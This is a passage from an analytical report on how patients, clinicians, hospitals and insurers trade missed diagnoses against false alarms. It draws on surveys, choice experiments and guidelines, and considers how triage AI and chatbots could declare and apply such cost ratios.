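For cancer, 27 of the 72 patients and 3 of the 50 professionals chose the enhanced scan at every false-alarm rate offered. Boone and colleagues call them non-traders, but they may still give false alarms some weight, since their answers show only that their ratio was above 4,250:1. The experiment could hardly have tested a higher ratio, because at the highest rate the scan already flags nine in ten healthy people.

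These people may have held unusually strong values, or they may have misunderstood the question. A pilot had raised the same doubt, so the researchers added "stress-slides", which reminded anyone who accepted the largest trade-off offered of the harms and let them reconsider. For cancer, 16 of 47 people changed their answer, and for polyps 11 of 31 did.

About a third of the initial refusals therefore did not last. The patients who held out were older and poorer than the other patients and had left school earlier, which could mean that more of them found the task confusing. Boone and colleagues also note that some patients do not know a false alarm can happen. But two-thirds kept to their answer after the harms were spelled out. Patients as a group would also have paid more than professionals for better cancer detection, typically £201–500 against £101–200, despite their lower incomes. Confusion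 about false alarms cannot explain that result, because it came from a separate question that did not involve them.

The slides were also one-sided. People who accepted every false alarm saw a reminder about perforated bowels, but those who refused early saw none about missed cancers. Such a reminder might have changed some of their minds too.

The patients' median is well above the professionals' however one interprets the non-traders. A quarter of all patients had a tipping point of 2,750 or lower, so leaving out all 27 non-traders would still give the remaining patients a median of about 2,750 or more, over twice the professionals' figure.

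### What people want from medical AI

Surveys about AI itself have mostly not asked how people would trade missed cases against false alarms. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, ran a discrete choice experiment with 802 Australians eligible for breast screening, all but one of them women. Each respondent chose ten times between two ways of using AI, which differed in the AI's role, accuracy, ownership, training data, privacy rules and waiting time for results.

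In the model, each extra day of waiting for results lowered an option's appeal by 0.030. Using AI as triage, so that specialists never look at mammograms the AI rates very low risk, lowered it by 0.628 compared with having two specialists who both see the AI's result. For women to accept triage, results would therefore have to come 21 days sooner (0.628 ÷ 0.030). Australian women currently wait about two weeks, so faster results alone could not make triage acceptable. For them to accept AI in place of one of the two specialists, results would have to come 10 days sooner.

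Those averages combine three groups with different preferences. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of the sample, who had no clear objection even to AI working alone. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% were concerned about it. Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI in ways that conflict with these preferences could cut screening participation by up to 22%.

None of this gives a ratio for how respondents weigh missed cancers against false alarms, because the survey described accuracy with one number, the share of radiologists that the AI outperforms. Pearce and colleagues chose this measure so that respondents wouldn't need to understand sensitivity and specificity. But two systems that both beat 95% of radiologists could differ greatly in how many cancers they miss and how many healthy women they recall. Respondents did learn from the survey that screening recalls about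 500 of every 10,000 women, of whom about 60 have cancer, and that another eight or nine are diagnosed within two years of a clear result. Only 16% already knew the first fact and 19% the second. Pearce and colleagues could easily have used these figures to ask respondents how they would trade recalls against missed cancers.

#### Separate questions about each error

In *Medical Staff and Resident Preferences for Using Deep Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2022) asked screening staff and residents in Shanghai to choose between options for an AI that screens photographs of the eye. The options varied in seven features, including the rates of missed diagnoses and false alarms (which the paper calls overdiagnosis), each ranging from none to 20%. Among the 39 staff members in charge of screening, a false alarm rate of 10% cut the odds of choosing an option by 39%, and a rate of 20% cut them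 by 49%. The rate of missed diagnoses had no statistically significant effect on their choices. Neither rate had a statistically significant effect on the choices of the 318 residents.

The staff probably gave missed eye disease some weight, although the result taken literally implies they gave it none. The AI flagged about 7,000 of some 40,000 residents in 2021. If a similar share really had eye disease, a 10% miss rate would affect fewer than 2 of every 100 people screened, and a 10% false-alarm rate more than 8. Someone who considered a miss nearly five times as bad as a false alarm would then mind the two rates equally. Residents can also have a free photograph every year, so disease missed one year may be found the next. With only 39 respondents, a real but moderate effect could also have gone undetected.

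Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation for the residents' answers, suggesting that residents leave questions of accuracy to their doctors. The residents strongly preferred a doctor's involvement, and a fully automated system cut the odds of their choosing an option by 76%. They may also have struggled to weigh seven features at once, which would explain why they objected more to paying 80 yuan than to paying 160.

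#### Radiologists and their software

Radiologists who use AI tools often complain about false alarms. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in a US network whose software marks suspected bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Only 12 (18.5%) agreed that its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. A third said the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. Brain imaging specialists were more likely to say this (12 of 23) than other radiologists (10 of 42).

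These radiologists may still care a lot about missed bleeds. They read every scan themselves, so the software helps only when it finds a bleed they would have overlooked, and several wrote that it mostly flagged obvious ones. If a tool raises 50 false alarms for every bleed the radiologist would otherwise miss, even someone who would accept 40 false alarms to avoid one missed bleed should want it switched off. The same person might accept far more false alarms from a chatbot that nobody checks. The survey also measured only whether they found the current number of false alarms acceptable, not how many they would accept.

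*Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) found that 114 radiologists in Germany cared more about saving time than about detecting additional anomalies. Von Wedel and Hagist had planned to include tools that performed worse than the radiologist, but dropped them because the experts who tried out the survey avoided every such option. The experiment therefore could not test how many missed anomalies a radiologist would tolerate in return for speed.

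#### Chatbots

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many needless emergency visits patients would accept from a chatbot to avoid one missed emergency. The closest studies measure trust and general attitudes. In *Curiosity, reassurance and convenience* (2026), a survey of how the public uses generative AI for symptoms, 75.3% trusted it for self-care advice but only 38.0% for guidance on urgent care. People could distrust that guidance because they expect missed emergencies, needless alarms, or both. *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations* (2026), a choice experiment with 713 adults in Hong Kong, treats diagnostic accuracy as a single feature, as the Australian survey did. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries and found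 general support for AI and a preference for decisions led by physicians.

For now, anyone comparing a triage chatbot with patients' wishes has to use ratios of false alarms to missed cases from cancer screening. These are a poor substitute because a false alarm in triage means an evening in a waiting room and a miss can kill within hours, whereas a missed bowel cancer may still be found at the next screening.

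### The miss rates doctors say they accept

Emergency physicians have discussed acceptable miss rates for years, mainly for chest pain. *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* (2019) reports on a survey by Chin, Bloom and Thompson, who asked how often a doctor could acceptably miss conditions such as a heart attack, meningitis or a bleed around the brain if the patient were a member of the respondent's family. Emergency clinicians accepted a miss rate of 1 in 100 for nearly all the conditions, other physicians accepted 1 in 1,000, and patients and their relatives accepted about 1 in a million.

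The last figure is weak evidence of how patients weigh the two errors. Respondents picked from five options, and the two lowest were 0.1% and "less than one millionth of 1%". Anyone who wanted a rate even slightly below 0.1% had to choose the lowest one. The question also mentioned no downside to a lower rate, although at a threshold of one in a million hardly anyone with chest pain could go home. Chin suggests that emergency clinicians give higher figures because they know the actual miss rates, which most other doctors and patients do not.

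Emergency clinicians also disagree among themselves. The American College of Emergency Physicians recommends accepting a 1–2% rate of serious cardiac events within 30 days among chest-pain patients sent home. In a survey of 509 clinicians, 29% chose that range, while 47% would be comfortable only with a rate between 0.01% and 0.1%.

In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018) surveyed 313 Dutch family doctors about missed cases and unnecessary referrals for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. For patients without typical symptoms, most would accept no more than a 0.1–1% risk of missing it. The doctors most often said they would accept 10–25 unnecessary referrals for each true case, though many chose 5–10 or 25–50.

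Those two answers put limits on a doctor's ratio. If a doctor refers everyone above some risk threshold, the average risk must be below that threshold among patients kept at home and above it among those referred. If the doctor accepts a 1% risk at home and 10 unnecessary referrals per case, one in 11 referred patients has the condition. The threshold therefore lies between 1% and 9%, and the ratio between 10:1 and 99:1. At 0.5% and 25 referrals, the limits are 25:1 and 199:1.

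Doctors cannot reach both targets with clinical judgement alone. Harskamp and colleagues estimate that a miss rate below 1% would require them to refer virtually every patient with chest pain, while limiting unnecessary referrals to 25–50 per case would mean a miss rate of 1–5%. The combination these doctors want lies above their current ROC curve, so they cannot reach it by changing how they weigh misses against false alarms. A decision aid might help them reach it, and four in five said they would welcome one.

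The doctors who would accept a higher risk of missing a case also tended to accept fewer unnecessary referrals. One would expect this if the doctors really weigh the two errors differently, but not if they had answered at random.

### What doctors' decisions reveal

Surveys record what doctors say about missed cases and false alarms. Their preferences are hard to infer from what they do, because a doctor who raises many alarms may fear missing cases or may just be bad at telling sick patients from healthy ones. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu separate these two explanations for radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays in hospitals for US veterans.

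The study relied on patients reaching a particular radiologist more or less by chance. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, they would all be on the same ROC curve, and those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. But among the 3,199 radiologists in the data, those who diagnosed it more often also missed more cases, so their skill must differ.

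In the model that Chan, Gentzkow and Yu fit to these data, each radiologist sees a noisy signal of how ill the patient is. Skill, α, is the correlation between that signal and the truth. The radiologist considers a miss β times as bad as a false alarm and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal exceeds

τ = (v − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(β/(1 + β))) / α

Here v is the degree of illness that counts as pneumonia, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The formula applies the usual action threshold of 1/(1 + β) to a radiologist with imperfect information.

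The average radiologist weighed a miss 6.7 times as heavily as a false alarm, which is equivalent to an action threshold of 13%. The ratio was 5.6 at the 10th percentile and 7.9 at the 90th, so most radiologists had thresholds between 11% and 15%. Skill, measured as a correlation, ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th.

Putting the paper's estimates into the formula shows that a radiologist with a higher diagnosis rate doesn't necessarily care more about misses. Suppose two radiologists both have a ratio of 6.7, but one is at the 10th percentile of skill and the other at the 90th. The less skilled one diagnoses pneumonia in about 12% of patients at risk of it, compared with about 9.5% for the other, yet misses nearly three times as many cases. The less skilled radiologist is less certain about each patient, and someone who fears misses more than false alarms will diagnose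 more readily when uncertain. Skill accounts for 39% of the variation in diagnoses and nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows.

The model assumes that radiologists know how skilled they are. If some are overconfident, their overconfidence would look like a different weighting of missed cases against false alarms. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu acknowledge this alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same difficulty more generally, for any agent whose rationality is unknown.

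Medical Xpress' *Physicians and patients overestimate risk of death from acute coronary syndrome* (2015) reports a survey in which both groups overestimated the danger of a possible heart attack and the benefit of admission. Because these doctors overestimate the danger, a ratio calculated from patients' real risks would overstate how heavily they weigh a miss, as with chatbots. Some researchers doubt that ratios describe such decisions at all. *ED Protocols Might Add to Liability Exposure of Low-risk Chest Pain* quotes a team that studied physicians' reasoning about chest pain and concluded that models based on probability and utility were inadequate to describe it.

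### Differences within each group

In the colonography experiment, patients' and professionals' ratios for cancer overlapped little. The middle half of professionals had ratios between 750 and 2,250, while three-quarters of patients had ratios of 2,750 or above. For polyps, the middle half of patients ranged from 6 to 26 and the middle half of professionals from 2 to 10, which means that many patients agreed with many professionals. A ratio set at either group's median would be several times too high or too low for some members of that group.

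Emergency clinicians also differ in how often they admit patients. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, studied 392,676 visits to 691 clinicians in Massachusetts. The clinician at the 25th percentile admitted 36% of patients and the one at the 75th admitted 48%. Differences in patients' recorded conditions did not explain the variation.

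Individual clinicians were also not equally cautious about every complaint. For each of five common complaints, Smulowitz and colleagues ranked the clinicians by how far their admissions exceeded expectations, then checked whether the rankings agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings for chest pain and fainting scored 0.48, but those for urinary infections and fainting scored only 0.09. A clinician who admits nearly everyone who has fainted may be quite relaxed about infections. A single ratio would therefore describe a clinician's decisions badly, as it can a chatbot's.

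### Fear of lawsuits

A doctor who misses a heart attack may face a lawsuit, whereas a needless admission rarely leads to one. Some of the weight doctors give to misses may therefore reflect their own legal risk rather than the patient's interests. Chin suggests this is probably why emergency physicians said in a survey that they would accept a 1% miss rate, but admit patients as though they accepted none.

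Doctors' accounts support this. In *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* (2015), emergency physicians considered patients with suspected heart problems. In 29% of cases, they said they would not have admitted the patient if a miss rate of 1–2% had been officially acceptable. That is a large share, but the physicians were predicting what they would have done in a hypothetical situation, and they had a reason to blame the law.

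Smulowitz and colleagues found no such link in behaviour. They had measured each clinician's fear of malpractice claims with a questionnaire before analysing the admissions, and the scores had essentially no correlation with how often the clinician admitted patients. Scores for general willingness to take risks, from another questionnaire, were only slightly more correlated with admissions (−0.09). However, all the clinicians worked in one state under the same laws. If the threat of lawsuits makes them all more cautious to the same degree, comparing them with one another cannot reveal that effect.

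Comparing patients who can sue with patients who cannot is a better test. *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about a 2018 study by Frakes and Gruber, describes this comparison in the US military, where the law bars some patients from suing. Doctors treated those patients about 5% less intensively, and much of the difference came from fewer diagnostic tests. So the legal threat does change what doctors do, but by much less than the 29% in the survey. However, the 5% covers all care, while the 29% covers only the admission of patients with possible heart problems, where fear of a lawsuit may be strongest.

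AI alerts may add to that fear. In the survey of the brain-bleed detector, 21 of the 65 radiologists said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software, and one wrote that it could "frame" them. Only 2 trusted it when it disagreed with their first impression. Radiologists who feel vulnerable may order another scan or consult a colleague about an alert they believe is false, which makes false alarms more expensive for the patient and the hospital.

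## What health organisations prefer, and whose preference should count

Health organisations also have to weigh missed cases against false alarms, and a few have published the balance they want. A hospital that installs a triage system will expect it to follow hospital policy, even where a patient would choose differently, so someone has to decide whose weighting the system applies.

### Published trade-offs

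The clearest figure comes from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015) recommends that family doctors refer a patient urgently, or order an urgent investigation such as an endoscopy, if at least 3% of patients with the same symptom turn out to have cancer. For a symptom exactly at this threshold, doctors refer 97 people without cancer for every 3 who have it, which implies a weighting of about 32:1 for a missed cancer against a false alarm. Few recommendations in the previous guideline used a threshold below 5%, so most of its ratios were 19:1 or lower.

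According to NICE, the group wanted to improve diagnosis but also considered the financial cost and clinical downsides of referring more people. The group chose the 3% threshold by consensus, and NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the approach as pragmatic. The group did not apply the threshold to blood tests and chest X-rays that family doctors can order themselves, presumably because a false alarm there has minor consequences. For children and young people it recommended action at risks below 3%, which makes sense if they lose more years of life when a cancer is missed.

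The American College of Surgeons publishes limits on both errors for ambulance crews deciding whether an injured person needs a specialist trauma centre. Its *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) accepts that up to 5% of severely injured patients may go to an ordinary hospital, and that 25% to 35% of the patients who go to a trauma centre may not have needed it. The 2006 edition allowed the second figure to reach 50%, according to Gianola, Castellini and colleagues (2021) in *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma*.

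The 5% is a share of severely injured people and the 35% is a share of the trauma centre's intake, so dividing 35 by 5 does not give the ratio of false alarms to missed cases. The table converts the limits into numbers of patients. At these limits, 5 of every 100 severely injured people go to the wrong hospital and 95 to the right one.

| Over-triage limit | Needless trips to a trauma centre | Needless trips per missed patient |
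|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32 | 6 |
| 35% | 51 | 10 |
| 50% | 95 | 19 |

Even these counts do not show how heavily the College weighs a missed case against a false alarm. That ratio depends on the level of risk at which crews would start taking patients to a trauma centre. Suppose crews see 1,000 injured people, of whom 100 are severely injured. At the limits of 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage, the average risk of severe injury is 65% among the 146 people they take to a trauma centre and 0.6% among the other 854. The crews' threshold could lie anywhere between those figures, so the ratio could be anything from about 0.5:1 to 170:1. The College's reasoning is more informative than its numbers. It gives priority to reducing under-triage, which can cause preventable deaths, whereas over-triage does the patient little medical harm but burdens trauma centres.

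A developer building these limits into software would have to check what each percentage is a share of. To judge how well a hospital decides when to call out its full trauma team, the same book calculates under-triage as a share of all patients who did not get the full team. In the example above, a 5% limit on that measure would allow the hospital to miss about 46 of the 100 severely injured patients instead of 5, though the missed patients would already be in a trauma centre. The current standards, the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), require centres to review both rates for their team call-outs.

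Trauma systems do not seem able to meet both limits. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system worldwide keeps under-triage to 5%, or even to the 10% that the Dutch Health Care Institute allows, without too much over-triage. In the review by Gianola and colleagues, only one adult triage tool had a reported miss rate below 5% when judged by injury severity, and it flagged 83% of the people without severe injuries. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports under-triage of 69% and over-triage of 53% in research on more than 93,000 adults first assessed at ordinary hospitals. An organisation can ask for fewer of both errors without choosing between them, so unreachable targets are weak evidence of how it weighs the two.

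Specialists have begun to set such limits for AI too. In *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, Triantafyllou, Tziatzios and colleagues (2026) set targets for software that reads videos from a swallowed camera. Their task force, which included patient representatives and an ethicist, voted on each target until more than 80% agreed. The software should have a sensitivity and specificity of at least 90% for polyps of 6 mm or more. It should raise no more false alarms than an expert reader, and ideally fewer than five per video. Software that selects low-risk patients for the capsule instead of a colonoscopy should be right about at least 95% of them. The task force offers these figures as benchmarks for research, not as requirements for clinical use.

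None of the targets sets how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If 10% of patients have such a polyp, software that just meets the targets of 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses 1 patient in 100 and falsely flags 9. The 95% target for selecting patients comes closest to setting a ratio. If the patients whom the software rates as low-risk have an average risk of 5%, its threshold is at least 5%, which means it treats a miss as at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm. More cautious software, with a higher ratio, would also meet the target. A miss at this stage is also less serious than it sounds, because the patient still gets the capsule, which may find the disease.

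### What drives an organisation's ratio

A full hospital has a reason to accept more missed emergencies. Suppose a hospital with free beds considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless visit, so it wants to see anyone whose risk of an emergency is above 9%. Once it is full, each new arrival delays someone else's care, and suppose that delay does as much harm as one needless visit. Because the delay occurs whether or not the new arrival is ill, it raises the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 2 and lowers the net benefit of catching an emergency from 10 to 9. The ratio falls to 4.5:1, and the risk above which the hospital wants to see a patient doubles to 18%.

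The American College of Surgeons makes the same allowance for disasters, when it says crews should minimise over-triage because it can reduce other patients' chances of survival. Capacity is also short in normal times. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) found that more than a third of major trauma patients were under-triaged, and that the top two levels of trauma centre would need to expand by 51.5% to take them all.

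Staff time works in a similar way. A capsule video can contain 50,000 frames, and a clinician has to check every one that the software flags. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms tire readers and lead them to ignore even correct alerts. Suppose the software finds 90 of every 100 polyps and the reader wrongly dismisses 2% of its correct alerts. About 88 polyps then reach the report. If a more sensitive setting finds 95, but the extra false alarms lead the reader to dismiss 10% of the correct alerts, only about 86 reach the report. Once extra alarms cause more misses than they prevent, even someone who cared only about misses would want fewer alarms.

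Legal liability can be a reason to avoid both missed cases and false alarms. Doctors fear lawsuits over missed cases, and US law also imposes civil penalties on hospitals that fail to provide emergency care in time. But Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that false alarms can also cause legal trouble if they lead to unnecessary procedures.

Payment may matter too, though the evidence is indirect. RT Magazine reports a study of severely injured Americans whose first hospital was a lower-level trauma centre or had no trauma centre. Fewer than half moved on to a top-level centre, and patients with public insurance were less likely to move. That association does not prove that hospitals responded to payment. The College's 2014 standards require doctors to base urgent transfers solely on the patient's needs, regardless of insurance network or ability to pay. Payment also affects which AI hospitals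 adopt. In NEJM AI's *What Values are in AI?* (2025), the Harvard researcher Isaac Kohane says that AI is spreading fastest where reimbursement drives it. Software that optimises billing is advancing rapidly, while radiologists and dermatologists do not yet broadly use AI to interpret images.

### Insurers and other payers

A hospital that misses an emergency harms its own patient and may be held responsible. An insurer deciding whether to pay for a treatment faces different consequences. If it wrongly refuses (the equivalent of a missed case), the patient goes without treatment and the insurer keeps the money. If it wrongly approves, the insurer pays for the treatment, and everyone who pays premiums eventually shares the cost.

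Suppose a treatment costs $10,000. An insurer that refuses it saves that sum whether or not the patient needed it, but a wrongful refusal may later cost the insurer money in appeals, fines or hospital bills. If those later costs average $50,000, the insurer saves money by approving any request with more than a 20% chance of being justified, which means weighing a wrongful refusal four times as heavily as an unnecessary approval. If they average only $8,000, the insurer saves money by refusing every request, even when the patient certainly needs the treatment.

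This calculation includes harm to the patient only if someone makes the insurer pay for it. A regulator could therefore alter the insurer's weighting by raising the penalty for wrongful refusals, without changing the software. A company that reviews claims for an insurer and earns a share of the savings likewise profits from every refusal unless its contract makes it pay for wrongful ones.

Payers have a legitimate interest in avoiding false alarms. Money spent on needless treatment cannot pay for anyone else's care, and the treatment can harm the patient. NICE counted financial costs too when it set its 3% threshold, but it published the threshold, so doctors and patients can see and challenge it.

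*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) shows how easily a language model can take on a payer's priorities. It describes a 14-year-old boy who is short but not extremely so, at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 ng/L in a stimulation test, below the US cutoff for a normal result (10) but above the cutoff used in many other countries (7). The boy might think that even 2 cm of extra height is worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor might weigh rare side effects against a small or non-existent gain.

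The researchers gave GPT-4 this case and told it to answer as the doctor, the insurance company or the parents. According to JournalFeed's *Medical AI*, the model's answer supported growth hormone when it was told to be the doctor and opposed it when told to be the insurer. This shows that an operator could build in a payer's weighting with a sentence or two that patients never see, though a single demonstration with explicit instructions does not show that any insurer's software is biased. Yu and colleagues ask how financial forces will shape the creation and use of such models, but do not answer the question.

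### A patient at 5% risk

Patients and hospitals can disagree even when nobody stands to profit. Suppose a triage system estimates that a caller has a 5% chance of an emergency. The caller considers a missed emergency 30 times as bad as a needless visit, so they would prefer to go in whenever the chance is above 3.2%. The hospital considers it only 10 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 9.1%, so it would prefer that the caller stay at home.

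If 1,000 such callers went in, 50 would have an emergency and 950 would not need to be there, which is 19 unnecessary visits for each emergency. The caller would accept up to 30 unnecessary visits per emergency and the hospital up to 10, so they disagree about whether the caller should go in, though neither has made a mistake.

The two disagree only about risks that fall between their thresholds. Passing the call to a nurse may move the estimated risk out of that range, but if it stays at 5%, someone's weighting has to decide what happens.

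#### The patient

The caller bears the consequences of a missed emergency, which is a good reason to let the caller decide. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) take this general position in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, and the action threshold is one of the choices those values should inform. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns that AI could bring back paternalism in the form of "computer knows best", giving the example of an algorithm that picks the treatment with the longest life expectancy for a patient who would rather have less pain.

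The argument is most convincing in cases like that example, where the burdens fall on the patient alone. An emergency visit also takes up a bed and a doctor's time, and the caller has no special authority to decide for the next person in the queue. The caller may also not hold firmly to the stated ratio. In the colonography experiment, about a third of the people who had accepted every false alarm changed their answer after a reminder of the harms.

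A chatbot, however, can only advise, and the caller can still go to hospital. If it applies the hospital's ratio without saying so, it keeps callers at home only because they assume the advice serves their own interests. The chatbot could avoid relying on that assumption by telling the caller that the risk is about 5% and that the hospital asks people at that level to wait.

#### The clinician

Doctors and nurses can notice things that the software has no record of, and they are accountable for the result. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) describes ordinary practice as a clinician informally finding out what matters most to the patient and trying to achieve it. If clinicians did this well, their decisions would already reflect patients' values.

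But they often disagree with one another, as the wide differences in emergency admission rates suggest. In an experiment with AI models, Kohane personally chose which patient should get a scarce appointment in each of 200 pairs of invented patients. Three leading models of the time agreed with those choices only a little more often than chance (kappa 0.17 to 0.23). Kohane then changed the standard for a related set of pairs so that patients with eye pain always went first, and the models' ranking by how well they adapted to it changed greatly.

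The experiment shows that a model's apparent alignment depends on whose judgement serves as the standard, although the models are long out of date and choosing between two patients differs from setting a threshold. A hospital that tunes a system to match one senior doctor builds that doctor's values into it. Someone who consults a chatbot at night usually has no clinician to make the decision.

#### The organisation

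A single threshold gives people at the same risk the same advice and lets a hospital plan for how many patients will come. It also makes care depend less on which doctor a patient sees. NICE notes that referral and testing for cancer vary considerably, and that differences between populations cannot fully explain this. Patients and doctors can challenge a published threshold much more easily than they can challenge thousands of private judgements.

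The drawback of a single threshold is that it suits few people exactly. Suppose half of a hospital's callers consider a missed case 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the other half consider it 5 times as bad, and the hospital uses 10 times for everyone. At a 5% risk, the hospital tells everyone to stay at home, though the more cautious half would rather go in. At a 12% risk, it tells everyone to come in, though the less cautious half would rather stay at home. Yu and colleagues argue more generally that methods for combining a group's preferences have inherent limits, and that the result may not match what any individual wants.

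The organisation's claim to decide also depends on who bears the burden of false alarms. The organisation has a strong claim when needless visits delay other patients' care, because no individual caller can speak for those patients. If it keeps the money it saves from fewer visits, as an insurer does, its claim is weak.

#### Choice within limits

NICE's cancer guideline already combines a common threshold with room for individual choice. Doctors do not have to follow it, and NICE expects them to consider each patient's needs, preferences and values alongside it. A hospital could run its triage system similarly, using a ratio of 10:1 for callers who express no view and letting others choose any ratio up to 30:1. The system would then send in the caller at 5%, but not a caller at 2% who wanted 100:1.

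The hospital could estimate the extra demand in advance. If 1,000 callers a month have risks between the two thresholds, averaging 5%, and 400 of them choose to go in, about 20 of those 400 will have an emergency. If the hospital can't handle 400 extra patients a month, it can lower the upper limit.

Someone still has to set the limits, so this arrangement reduces the conflict but does not remove it. It also favours people confident enough to state a preference, unless the system prompts everyone for one.

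### The case for a declared default

Many callers will not state a preference, and some will be too ill or frightened to think about one. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system obtain explicit priorities before recommending an action. If nobody has specified a trade-off, the system should ask or apply a clearly stated default that prioritises safety.

Even without instructions, a system weighs missed cases against false alarms in some ratio, so declaring a default replaces a hidden value judgement with one that people can inspect. The case for accepting more false alarms to miss fewer emergencies is that a missed emergency can be fatal, while a needless visit usually takes up an evening.

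The proposal leaves several things unsettled, starting with the ratio. Ratios of 5:1 and 100:1 both prioritise safety, but their thresholds are 17% and 1%. The hospital's 10:1 and the caller's 30:1 also prioritise safety, so the principle can't be used to choose between them. A useful declaration would have to state a specific threshold, such as "this service recommends emergency care when the risk is above 5%".

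Yamin and colleagues also do not say whose answer should count when the system asks. They mention users, experts, institutions and others the decision affects, but do not rank them. The ratio a chatbot gets will depend on whether it asks the caller or takes its instructions from the operator.

Asking also takes time, and few people think of missed cases and false alarms as a ratio. The system needs to ask only when the answer could change its advice. If a missed case can reasonably count as 5 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the answer could change the advice only for callers with a risk between 2% and 17%. The system could also ask in plain terms. At a 5% risk, it might tell the caller that 19 out of 20 people in the same position turn out not to need emergency care, then ask whether they want to go in tonight.

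A more serious difficulty is that a default can affect people who had no part in choosing it. If a chatbot company picks a cautious ratio and the false-alarm rate rises by one percentage point, another 10,000 of every million healthy people who ask for advice will be told to go to hospital, and hospitals will have to cope with them. This is a reason to involve hospitals in setting the ratio and to adjust it where emergency departments are full. Leaving the default undeclared would not solve the problem, because an undeclared default can send just as many people to hospital without anyone knowing why.

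Publishing the cost ratio would fit a broader proposal to label clinical AI. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a plan by a group led by Kohane for labels that show whether a tool prioritises saving costs, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* adds that recommendations shaped by financial incentives or institutional priorities can look objective when nobody discloses those influences. But Basu (2026) points out in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that no data yet exist to fill in such labels. The cost ratio would be a good first entry because researchers can infer it from a model's decisions without relying on the developer's description.

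### Are different thresholds unfair?

If patients can choose their own ratio, two callers with the same 5% risk may get different advice. Neither has much reason to complain if the advice suits their own values and leaves nobody else worse off.

Personal thresholds are harder to defend when beds are scarce. Suppose one caller has a 5% risk of an emergency and considers a missed emergency 30 times as bad as a false alarm, while another has an 8% risk and considers it 10 times as bad. Under personal thresholds, the first caller would get the hospital's only free bed despite having the lower risk. Over 100 such pairs, the hospital would find 5 emergencies instead of 8. The callers who stayed at home accepted their risk, but a hospital short of beds can reasonably put the most likely emergencies first. That justifies tighter limits on choice at busy times, but not ignoring preferences when there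 is room.

Preferences also differ between social groups. In the colonography experiment, the patients who accepted every false alarm were older and poorer than the others and had left school earlier. A system that followed their answers would send more of them for invasive tests. This is not unjust if the answers reflect their values, but if some of them did not understand that a healthy person can test positive, the system would expose poorer patients to more needless procedures. A system that lets patients choose therefore has to check that they understand the choice.

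Patients are sometimes treated differently for reasons other than preference. Few people would object to NICE's lower threshold for children. A difference is easier to justify when it reflects how much harm each error would do to the patient, or how the patient views that harm. Insurance status reflects neither, so if payment explains why publicly insured trauma patients were less likely to reach a top-level centre, those patients were treated unfairly. Older patients in that study were also less likely to be moved to one, but this is harder to judge because it could reflect their own wishes, a smaller expected benefit or neglect.

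Using the same threshold for everyone does not guarantee fairness. Yu and colleagues discuss a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, which brought the estimates closer to measured kidney function. Doctors use thresholds on this estimate for decisions such as who is eligible for a transplant. Major hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay eligibility for Black patients, even though the threshold was the same for everyone. A national task force recommended a new formula without race.

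Triage software could produce a similar effect by accident. Suppose a hospital chooses 10:1 for everybody and sets the cut-off at 9.1%, but the software underestimates risk by a third for one group of patients. The software then recommends that those patients go in only when their real risk reaches 13.6%, which in effect gives them a ratio of 6.3:1.

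## Measuring the gap between a system and a chosen preference

The simplest way to measure how far a system departs from a hospital's preference is to compare two ratios: the weight the hospital gives a missed case relative to a false alarm, and the weight implied by the system's decisions. But a small difference between the ratios can affect more patients than a large one. Adding up the system's errors, weighted by the hospital's ratio, is a better guide to harm, though it requires knowing which patients had an emergency.

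### The distance between two ratios

Subtracting the target ratio from a system's ratio treats errors above and below the target unevenly. With a target of 10:1, a system at 20:1 is off by 10 and a system at 5:1 is off by only 5, though each is wrong by a factor of two. In their study of diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues instead divide the system's implied ratio by the target and take the base-2 logarithm, so that each doubling or halving counts as one unit. A system at 100:1 is then 3.3 units from the target.

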